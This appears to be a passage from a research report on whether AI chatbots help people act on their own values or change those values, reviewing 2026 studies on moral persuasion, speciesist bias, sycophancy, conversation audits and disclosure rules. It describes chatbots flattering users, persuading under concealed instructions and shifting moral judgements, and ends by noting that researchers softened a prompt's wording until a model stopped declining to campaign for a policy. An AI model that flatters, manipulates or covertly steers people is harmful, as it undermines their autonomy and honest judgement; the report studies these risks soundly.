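The research organisation Forethought has proposed tools that would go beyond coaching toward a single goal. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note from January, sets out how such tools might work but does not test them. Three of the designs bear on the value-action gap:

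- A reflection coach would let the user do most of the talking, ask questions, and help them separate what they want from what they think they should want. It would then suggest small experiments and check in later.
- A decision aid would find out what matters to the user, research the options and write a short brief on the trade-offs. Users could expand any part of it. One suggested starting point is consumer decisions, such as choosing a second-hand car.
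- A "guardian angel" would run alongside the user's email, chats and other tools. If the user seemed about to act against their stated values, it could ask a question, give a warning or offer an alternative.

The guardian angel is the most relevant design for someone who wants to buy better eggs because it would step in at the moment of choice, much like the question on the zoo's banner. It would also need access to a lot of private information, which Forethought suggests keeping on the user's own device where possible.

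Forethought describes several ways these tools could fail. The people with the most to gain from reflection may be the least willing to try it. A guardian angel that was often wrong would be annoying, and even an accurate one could seem paternalistic. Current LLMs also handle standard situations better than unusual ones, where details matter more. Forethought also warns that people could hand over their decisions entirely, and that similar tools, which it calls "fallen angels", would constrain or manipulate people's choices.

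Forethought wants a guardian angel to aim for choices that people will endorse later, but people may also endorse choices that a chatbot steered them toward, as in the bookshop experiment. If developers trained a guardian angel on users' later approval, it could become good at making people feel satisfied with whatever they chose. Judging it by how often users do what they wrote down beforehand would be safer. The office worker's guardian angel would then succeed only if the worker ate more lunches without meat.

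## When the conversation changes the values themselves

An AI coach could also close the value-action gap by changing a person's values instead of their actions. If the office worker came to think that eating meat was fine, their lunches would match their values without any change in what they ate. That match would not show that the coach had helped with the worker's original goal.

### How a study could miss the change

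Suppose that 60 of 100 shoppers say hens shouldn't live in cages, but only 20 of those 60 buy free-range eggs. The 40 shoppers who don't mind cages buy eggs from caged hens. So 60 shoppers buy eggs that match their values, including the 20 who buy free-range eggs and the 40 who don't mind cages. The table shows how different chatbots could change that number.

| What the chatbot does | Shoppers whose eggs match the values they state afterwards | Shoppers whose eggs match the values they stated beforehand |
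|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Helps 30 people who object to cages switch to free-range eggs | 90 | 90 |
| Convinces 30 people who object to cages but buy caged eggs that cages are fine | 90 | 60 |
| Convinces 30 people who don't mind cages to object to them and buy free-range eggs | 60 | 30 |

If researchers recorded values only after the conversation, a chatbot that talked 30 people out of their objection would score 90, the same as one that helped 30 people act on it. A randomised control group would not reveal the difference, because it would score 60 in both cases. This is another reason to record values beforehand. Recording them again afterwards would show whether they had changed.

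A change in values can be welcome. Someone who never thought about hens may be glad that a conversation made them care. But this differs from value-consistent change, and researchers should report it separately. A chatbot can also change what people buy without changing their values, by correcting a factual belief, such as one about how much space a caged hen has.

### Rules and consequences

Two experiments published in April 2026 tested whether chatbots can change people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to reason from either deontology, which judges an act by whether it obeys moral rules, or utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being.

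Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill any animal for food would refuse both beef and chicken. Someone who wants to reduce total suffering might replace chicken with beef, because a cow yields much more meat than a chicken. A chatbot that moved a person from one view to the other could change what their concern for animals requires, even if they cared about animals as much as before.

Lyu and colleagues measured moral reasoning with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm leads to a better overall outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves less, and both rules and consequences count against it. The standard method for separating the two assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U* and otherwise rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. That person rejects the harm in a share *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* of the dilemmas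 where rules and consequences agree, and (1 − *U*)*D* of those where they conflict. Subtracting the second share from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing dilemmas and four of the ten conflicting ones has *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.8.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before answering, about 50 exchanges per person in total. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. The table shows the average score for the kind of reasoning each chatbot promoted. At the start, these scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9.

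| Chatbot | Before | Right after each discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised people's scores for the kind of reasoning it promoted by about one standard deviation, and roughly three quarters of the rise remained two weeks later. Neither significantly changed scores for the other kind. These are large effects, and Lyu and colleagues take their persistence as a sign that people internalised the arguments.

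However, participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time. Some may have remembered what they had concluded about each one without reasoning differently in general. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have distinguished memory from a general change in reasoning.

The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to real issues. It randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to answer the dilemmas without one. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-based reasoning, which predicted less support for the policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this shift in reasoning lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and the intention to vote for each of the 11, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based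 chatbot had no such effect.

The resistance extended to both left-wing and right-wing policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are wary of endorsing anything that might break one. All 11 policies were new, so rejecting them was the cautious choice.

The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed answers to the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots, but not people's moral reasoning. People who reject harm in dilemmas may dislike new policies for other reasons. If so, changing their answers would not change their votes. The votes were also hypothetical.

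### Stricter or more lenient after five minutes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations. Its 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

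For four of the events, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the participant had rated the event above 5, and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four events, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all the events again.

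| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further in both directions, but neither additional shift was statistically significant, so the effects may not have grown.

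The sample is also very small, and only 26 of the people who returned had received arguments for a stricter view, because the others had not rated any of the relevant events low enough. A few unusual answers can move the average of such a small group a lot, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects.

Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, which a larger sample would not fix. Ratings are partly random, so someone who gives an event an unusually high 8 will probably rate it lower next time even without persuasion. This effect, called regression to the mean, can't be seen in the average for the neutral chats because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

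Teng and colleagues therefore compared the persuaded ratings with neutral-chat ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Right after the conversations, only the persuaded ratings had changed, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral chats fell (p = .005), while the persuaded ones did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues read this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the two sets of ratings also moved closer together, so the lasting effect is smaller than the table suggests.

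Even the immediate effect may not depend on which way the chatbot argued. Spending five minutes on any moral question might make people see the other side and move toward the middle. Randomizing the direction of the argument for every event would have solved both problems.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the influence. That is possible, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they had. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, which is a little closer to behaviour. Two weeks later, the overall change in those ratings was no larger for the persuasive chats than for the neutral ones.

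Both experiments measured judgements about particular cases, which are not quite the same as values. Someone can care about fairness as much as ever and still judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressures the manager faced. The experiments are good evidence that chatbots can change moral judgements immediately. The evidence that the changes last two weeks is fairly good for the long discussions and weak for the short ones. Longer follow-ups might well find smaller effects, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on political opinions had mostly faded after five to ten months.

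### What chatbots assume about animals

The researchers in both experiments told the chatbots what to promote. Ordinary chatbots acquire tendencies in training, and these could influence someone who only asked for help with dinner.

*Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 LLMs would recognise speciesism, or discrimination based on species, in 1,009 statements, such as one praising a new pigskin jacket, and whether they would object to it. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 37% as morally wrong. They judged 32% of the statements about using animals for food to be morally wrong, compared with 54% of those about fur.

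Whether 37% is too low depends on one's ethics. Every statement was in the first person, so the models may also have been reluctant to criticise the user. The researchers found a clearer sign of a double standard when they asked models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with 54.9% of the statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but objected to 78.7% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. They justified the violence in 24.4% of their texts about the farmed animals and 1.6% of their texts about the other three species.

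The models looked less biased on a psychological questionnaire about speciesism, scoring between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, compared with about 3.6 for Americans. An LLM's questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how it writes about food.

A chatbot that treats factory farming as normal could make a person's objection to it seem eccentric. Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that chatbots may entrench such attitudes because people see chatbots as neutral or expert, but they did not test the effect on users. They suggest training models to reject speciesism. That might help users who already care about farm animals, but it would pressure other users to change their values.

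### Chatbots that approve of what people did

Chatbots also tend to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy could weaken a value by excusing each lapse. Suppose the office worker admits to eating sausages three days in a row, and the chatbot replies, "You work hard and deserve a treat." The reply relieves the worker's cognitive dissonance. They may still say they care about pigs but come to think that caring requires less of them.

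*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 LLMs endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who received approval felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

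The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also did not record what participants valued beforehand, so they cannot tell whether a person who refuses to apologise is acting against their own values or was in the right. The experiments show that approval makes people less inclined to make amends, but not that it makes them act against their values.

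Participants rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again, which gives developers a reason to keep the flattery. Warnings may not help much, since in another of the experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Flattering advice could also affect what people do, since three quarters of those in the personal advice trial who had discussed a problem said they followed the chatbot's advice.

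Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have written that they want to eat less meat and having them tell a chatbot about a recent lapse. The researchers would randomly assign each person a chatbot that excuses the lapse, criticises it, or just helps plan the next meal. Keeping a food diary and asking people about their values again would show whether an excuse changes what they eat, what they say they value, or both.

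### Value judgements in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often such influence occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

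The paper illustrates distorted value judgements and distorted actions with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If talking to an AI pressures this person into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, the conversation has distorted their value judgement. If they still want to protect the forest but submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't reflect their position, the AI has distorted their action.

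The researchers could not see users' values, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far people left value judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI. In severe cases, a user might say that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance, or let it make many decisions in different areas of life. The rates below come from a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
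|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential to distort value judgements and 17,000 with severe potential to distort actions. The exact rates are uncertain because another LLM rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

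A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which does no damage if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Someone who asks Claude to plan a week of vegetarian meals lets it make a decision that involves their values, but may get exactly what they wanted.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values, and found them in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. That is about one in fifty of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort actions. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

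Such regret is the most direct evidence in the study, but it is ambiguous, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is a rejection. People can also act against their values without noticing, or notice and never tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figure as a probable lower bound.

Researchers who examined 1.5 million conversations found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, but they stress that this is not evidence that none occurred. Their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may not see anything wrong.

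Users often invited the influence by asking whether they were wrong or what they should do, and they rarely objected to the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Training a chatbot on immediate ratings could therefore reward conversations that people later regret.

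Measuring the harm itself would require a record of people's values from before they used the chatbot, which the transcripts lack. Volunteers could answer questions about what matters to them, use a chatbot as usual for several months, and then answer the same questions again before seeing their earlier answers. A randomly chosen group would have to go without the chatbot for the same period, because people's values also change on their own.

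## When persuasion toward a person's own values respects that person

A chatbot can leave someone's values unchanged and still treat them badly. Suppose the office worker's coach gets them to eat lentils by falsely claiming that the canteen's sausages gave people food poisoning. The worker is now eating the way they said they wanted to, and a trial would record a change consistent with their values, but the coach has lied to them. So we need to decide which kinds of help are acceptable, as well as gather evidence of which kinds work.

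### Help with an aim the person already has

The argument for such persuasion is that the aim comes from the person. If someone has said they want to eat less meat, a chatbot that helps them do it supplies only the means. Food companies advertise burgers to the same person without asking what they value, so if nobody else makes the case for eating less meat, the person hears only from sellers.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar point in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without removing options or changing prices much. They observe that some firms sell cigarettes and others sell help with quitting, and that if people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, we may all have an interest in which firms succeed. The economist Sugden quotes this passage in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016).

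This argument supports a counterweight to advertising, but no particular method. A misleading advert for bacon doesn't excuse a misleading message against it.

Persuasion about farm animals can also be justified by its benefit to the animals. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes nudges that benefit the person choosing from nudges that reduce harm to others. A nudge toward free-range eggs is mostly for the hens' benefit. A campaigner might be right to persuade shoppers for the hens' sake, whatever the shoppers value, but can claim to be helping them act on their own values only if they care about the hens' welfare.

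### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which finds the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

| What the person wants beforehand | Sunstein's example | Does the nudge meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| They have a clear aim | Luke sometimes forgets his heart medication, and his doctor texts him reminders | Yes, because it serves his aim |
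| They have a clear aim but lack self-control | Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic images on the packets get him to quit | Yes, because he welcomes the help |
| They have no settled preference | Mary is happy with whichever health plan she gets by default | Yes, but so would the opposite nudge |

The office worker's lunchtime reminder is like Luke's text message. A shopper who has never thought about hens may be more like Mary. They might be content with cheap eggs if no chatbot spoke to them, and equally content with free-range eggs if one did.

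Sugden thinks many more people are like Mary than *Nudge* implies. The book equates a person's own judgement with what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This assumes that everyone has stable "latent" preferences underneath their mistakes, which Sugden sees no good psychological reason to believe. More people choose fruit when a cafeteria puts it at the front, and this may be just as true of people who make no mistakes. In that case there is no hidden preference to recover, and whoever arranges the food is deciding what is good for the customers. The philosopher Hausman (2022) raises the same problem in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, since behavioural economists themselves have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options.

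Sugden also doubts that most people see their unhealthy choices as failures. If someone asked Jane, who is overweight and knows what dieticians advise, why she usually chooses cake, she might say she can't resist it. She might also say that a long life doesn't appeal to her, that expert advice keeps changing, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Only someone who says they can't resist is admitting to a mistake by their own standards, and Sugden guesses that few people would say that.

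Sunstein replied with a quick online survey of about 200 people, in which 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control. But the question covered everything from eating to saving money, and it began by saying that many people have such an issue. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, points out that this opening is a nudge, and suggests counting how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock over a year came from a different person, only about 6% of users would have used it, though many of the others may have had no gambling problem to control. Neither figure measures how many people want help with what they eat.

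Sugden agrees that the standard works for reminders like Luke's and for people who admit to a self-control problem. These cases cover most coaching toward goals people set themselves. The dispute matters more for chatbots that approach people who haven't asked for anything.

Recording people's values beforehand only partly answers Sugden, because the values people report depend on context too. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he would lose without it. Sugden adds that Thomas might then read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Similarly, a shopper might favour free-range eggs in a survey about farm animals and cheap eggs while working out the household budget, without being mistaken either time.

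Researchers could ask about the eggs in both contexts, a few weeks apart. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose free-range eggs in the animal survey, and 45 of those 60 choose them again when budgeting. A chatbot that encourages those 45 to buy free-range eggs is probably serving their own values. It should help the other 15 think about the trade-off without pushing them either way.

### Wanting a desire to win

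The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered another way to identify what a person really wants. In his 1971 account, as summarised in course notes from Pomona College, people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. If they take the drug anyway, they can truthfully say that a force other than their own made them do it. A "wanton" also has conflicting desires but has no preference about which one they act on. In Frankfurt's view, people have free will when they are free to act on the desires they want to act on.

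This distinction separates people who would give identical answers in a survey. Two people might both love bacon and say that pigs matter to them, but one wishes the craving would go away, while the other is glad to enjoy bacon and would like farms to treat pigs better. Helping them resist bacon would respect the first person's wishes but not the second's. A chatbot could tell them apart by asking, "When you want bacon but also feel bad about the pigs, which feeling would you like to win?"

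Frankfurt also thought that people can feel they lack free will when they act as they want to but know this is not their own doing. If a chatbot secretly swapped the bacon in someone's grocery order for a vegetarian alternative, the order might match what they wish they wanted, but they would have had no part in the decision. Writing an if-then plan and sticking to it would be their own doing, even if a chatbot suggested the format.

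But a persuasive chatbot could change which desire someone wants to act on, and a desire it has just created may feel as much their own as any other. Chatbots can shift moral judgements at least temporarily, so researchers should ask Frankfurt's question both before and after the persuasion.

### When other values compete

One objection to this kind of persuasion is that stated values compete with other values that are just as real. Someone who cares about hens may also make their grandmother's chicken soup every Friday and have only £40 a week for food. An AI that mentions only the hens treats the soup and the budget as obstacles, when they may matter more to this person.

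Sunstein's example of George shows how hard it can be to tell which choice fits a person's values. George cares about both the environment and money. He is content with cheap electricity from coal, but when the government switches everyone to slightly more expensive wind power unless they opt out, he is content with that too. A chatbot that accused him of betraying his values by using coal would be deciding for him that the environment matters more than money.

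The best reply is that people often act out of habit or go by the price label without weighing their values, and a reminder lets them consider a value they had neglected. They still know about the soup and the £40 and can decide that those matter more. This reply works only if the chatbot accepts that decision. If it treats every refusal as an excuse to overcome, it is no longer helping the person weigh their values.

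A coach could avoid much of the conflict by asking what someone doesn't want to give up before suggesting changes. The person could keep the soup and change weekday lunches first. Researchers would also have to stop treating every refusal as a failure, because someone who keeps buying cheap eggs after careful thought may be acting on their values.

### Who picks the value

Another objection is that the persuader chooses which value to bring up. Most people care about their health, the climate, animals, money and their family, and a campaigner will mention whichever helps the cause.

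In the 2026 Blog of the APA essay *Should Vegan Advocacy Meet People Where They Are?*, the philosopher Friderike Spang examines "tailored advocacy," in which advocates give climate arguments to people who worry about the climate and health arguments to people who worry about their health. This approach is attractive because it avoids the cognitive dissonance that leads meat eaters to shut out talk of animal suffering.

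Spang worries that this can harm animals in the long run. If campaigners leave animals out of their arguments, people may come to see animal farming as a problem only for the planet or for human health, which makes it harder to argue for legal protection. Those reasons could also disappear if new technology cut methane emissions from cows and new medicines reduced the health risks of eating meat. Someone who avoids animal products only for the environment might still buy leather because they consider it greener than synthetic materials. Spang is unsure which strategy is best.

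Spang probably underestimates how many people will listen to arguments about animals. Spang thinks the audience is mainly people who already avoid animal products, but vegetarian burgers made up a larger share of the zoo restaurant's sales to ordinary visitors when a banner there had a question about animal welfare on it. The meta-analysis of meat trials also found no clear advantage for health or climate appeals, so campaigners who use those appeals instead may gain little to offset the drawbacks Spang describes.

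Tailoring can also mislead the listener. Suppose a chatbot whose aim is to help pigs talks to someone about their blood pressure. Everything it says about bacon might be true, but it has no reason to mention that they could eat fish instead. The listener thinks they are getting health advice, but they are getting only the health advice that also helps pigs.

No persuader can mention everything, and we don't usually blame a friend for choosing the reasons they think will matter to us. This selection becomes unfair when people mistake a campaigner for a neutral adviser. A chatbot can avoid this by letting people name their own values, stating its goal, and mentioning options that serve those values but not the cause it promotes.

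### Guilt and pressure

Sharing someone's aim doesn't make every way of persuading them acceptable. Sunstein counts Ted's case as a success because Ted wanted to quit smoking and is glad he did. But Ted quit because he couldn't bear to look at the images on the packets, so he may not have weighed any reasons. A chatbot could make someone feel bad in ways that have even less to do with judgement, such as by telling a parent, "Imagine how ashamed your children would be if they saw you buying that."

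The best reply is that guilt can be a reasonable response to the facts. Someone who cares about pigs and learns how they live on some farms has a reason to feel bad about buying bacon, and sparing their feelings would mean hiding the facts. Discomfort may also help persuade people, as shame may have in the *Dominion* trial.

We can often separate such guilt from pressure by asking whether the message would work just as well if the facts were different. Accurate footage of a crowded pig farm is irrelevant if the bacon comes from a better farm. The line about ashamed children would work for any product, which is a good sign that it bypasses judgement.

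Campaigners would probably lose little by giving up such pressure, since the choice of strategy made only a small difference in the petition experiments. The office worker could also set limits in advance, such as one reminder a day and no pictures.

### Using someone's values against them

The knowledge that helps a chatbot support someone's values would also help a seller exploit them. Suppose a coach has recorded that someone objects to keeping hens in cages, has £40 a week for food and gives in when tired. A helpful coach would use this to send a reminder before the evening shop, but a seller could use it to send a discount on caged eggs at the same moment or put a picture of a meadow on the box. The chatbots in the bookshop were already much more likely to claim that a book suited the reader's tastes if it was sponsored.

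One reply is that personalisation has added little to persuasion so far, and that sellers can learn a lot from people's purchases anyway. Refusing to build coaches would deny buyers help without taking that information away from sellers. But the personalisation experiments mostly used demographics or political opinions. Nobody has tested personalisation based on a list of the moments when someone's willpower fails, and such a list could be much more useful to a seller.

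A better reply is that the shop doesn't need the list, because the person's device could keep it and send the shop only the instruction "free-range eggs, up to £4". The shop would learn what the person wants to buy, but not why they want it or when they are likely to give in. The person should also be able to read and delete the list, and the coach's developer should not be allowed to sell it.

### A symmetry test

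All of these objections raise the question of whether the system follows the person's values or the persuader's cause. A proposed symmetry test, which nobody appears to have run, would check whether the system gives equal help to someone whose stated values conflict with that cause.

Imagine that an animal charity offers a coaching app to two people. One wants to eat less meat because of how farm animals live, but keeps giving in to temptation at the canteen. The other used to refuse the lamb their father cooks at Easter and has decided that sharing the family meal matters more, but keeps giving in to friends who disapprove of eating it. The app's persuasion respects both people if it gives them equally useful plans and equally accurate information, and doesn't argue with either goal unless asked.

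Researchers could start without any human participants:

1. They write pairs of requests that match in length, difficulty and detail but have opposite goals.
2. They send each request to the app in a separate conversation.
3. Raters score from 1 to 7 how well each reply helps with the stated goal. Half of the raters are sympathetic to the charity's cause and half are not, because the replies will reveal the goal.
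4. The researchers average the difference in scores across the pairs.

If the differences have a standard deviation *s*, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of *δ* is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *δ*².

With *s* = 1.5 and *δ* = 0.3 points, that is 196 pairs, which is cheap compared with a trial of what people eat.

A symmetrical system could also raise consistency more in a mixed population. In the example from the start of the report, where 60% of people held a value, the best message raised consistency by 10 percentage points. If a system instead helped 20% of the holders and 20% of the others act on their own values, the gain would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 20 points.

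The test could catch bias in either direction. For example, the LLMs that objected to violence against dogs much more often than to violence against pigs might help more readily with the Easter lamb than with the meatless lunches. But the test wouldn't catch a system that manipulated both people equally, so it can't replace checks on how a system persuades.

Some people will object that the symmetry test is wrong in principle, because eating lamb harms a lamb and a good system shouldn't help with it, just as a coach shouldn't help someone who enjoys dogfighting to do more of it. This is a serious argument, but it rests on the animals' interests, not on the values of the person eating. A charity that accepts it can justifiably fail the test, as long as it presents its chatbot as a campaigner and not as a personal coach.

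### Consent and disclosure

Sunstein calls a satnav mildly paternalistic because its directions are supposed to be better than the driver's own. Sugden replies that drivers choose to use it, just as people hire a mechanic or a gardener, and that calling all hired expertise paternalistic would make the word meaningless. An AI coach that someone sets up is hired help in this sense, but a chatbot that starts a conversation for a campaign isn't. People also can't agree to persuasion they don't know about. In the petition experiments, for instance, the chatbots had instructions to get signatures without revealing that aim.

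Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether knowing this is enough to protect people from unwanted influence. In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK talked with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people saw before and during the chat.

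| What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice made no meaningful difference. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of the people who got the notice remembered it. The notice probably had no meaningful effect because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 to 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot.

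Disclosing the aim roughly halved the persuasive effect. Compared with the AI notice alone, it reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't get significantly angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They did not leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice.

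An honest campaign might lose less than half of its effect. The full notice quoted the chatbot's instructions and warned people that it had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade them, which would make most of us suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the aim from the effect of the concealment. A future experiment should include a chatbot that says, "I work for an animal charity and I'd like to persuade you to try free-range eggs," because it would have no concealment to disclose.

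The experiment also measured opinions on policies chosen because chatbots had previously changed many people's minds about them. We don't know whether disclosure would reduce signatures or purchases by as much. If disclosure had halved the effect in the March petition experiment, the chatbots would still have raised signing by about 10 percentage points.

In the bookshop experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had a smaller effect, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. This is possibly because a label identifies a product as sponsored, whereas the notice in the policy experiment described what the chatbot would try to do to the reader. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may also get used to such notices and start ignoring them.

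They suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model for future rules. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but it requires political adverts to include a label marking them as political, the sponsor's name, and an explanation of how personal data was used to choose the audience.

### Accuracy

Disclosing a chatbot's aim may make people more critical, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps them reject false claims and keep true ones. They may discount everything the chatbot says, including any facts that are correct and useful to them. The comparison of AI with human persuaders also showed that we can't rely on the audience to notice mistakes.

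The persuader therefore has to check the facts. A charity could give its chatbot a short list of verified claims with sources, and keep transcripts so that outsiders can see whether it said anything else. A campaign can also misstate its aim, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of that aim to be binding and auditable.

### What the law and developers forbid

The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Under *Article 5* of the Act, the ban applies only when several conditions hold together:

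- The AI system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

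The European Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters for chatbots because they can come up with tactics that aren't in their instructions.

The ban's harm condition excludes most of the persuasion discussed here. The coach that invented a food-poisoning scandal deceived the office worker and changed what they ate, but eating lentils isn't a significant harm. Nor does a chatbot cause significant harm by talking someone into a sponsored novel. A company could therefore comply with the ban and still fail every standard in this section, though other laws, such as those against misleading advertising, may apply.

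Some AI developers set broader rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but none of the changes it describes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, which matters more now that it has tested adverts in ChatGPT.

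Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule resembles the distinction between guilt that responds to facts and mere pressure. It would allow an accurate description of a pig farm but not the line about ashamed children.

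These rules describe what developers intend, and models don't always behave that way. In their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people without telling them so. Beforehand, they had it write several opening messages for each policy. They report having to change only one policy, a flat tax, because the model declined to campaign for it in 5 of 10 attempts. After they softened the wording slightly, it argued for the tax in all 10.
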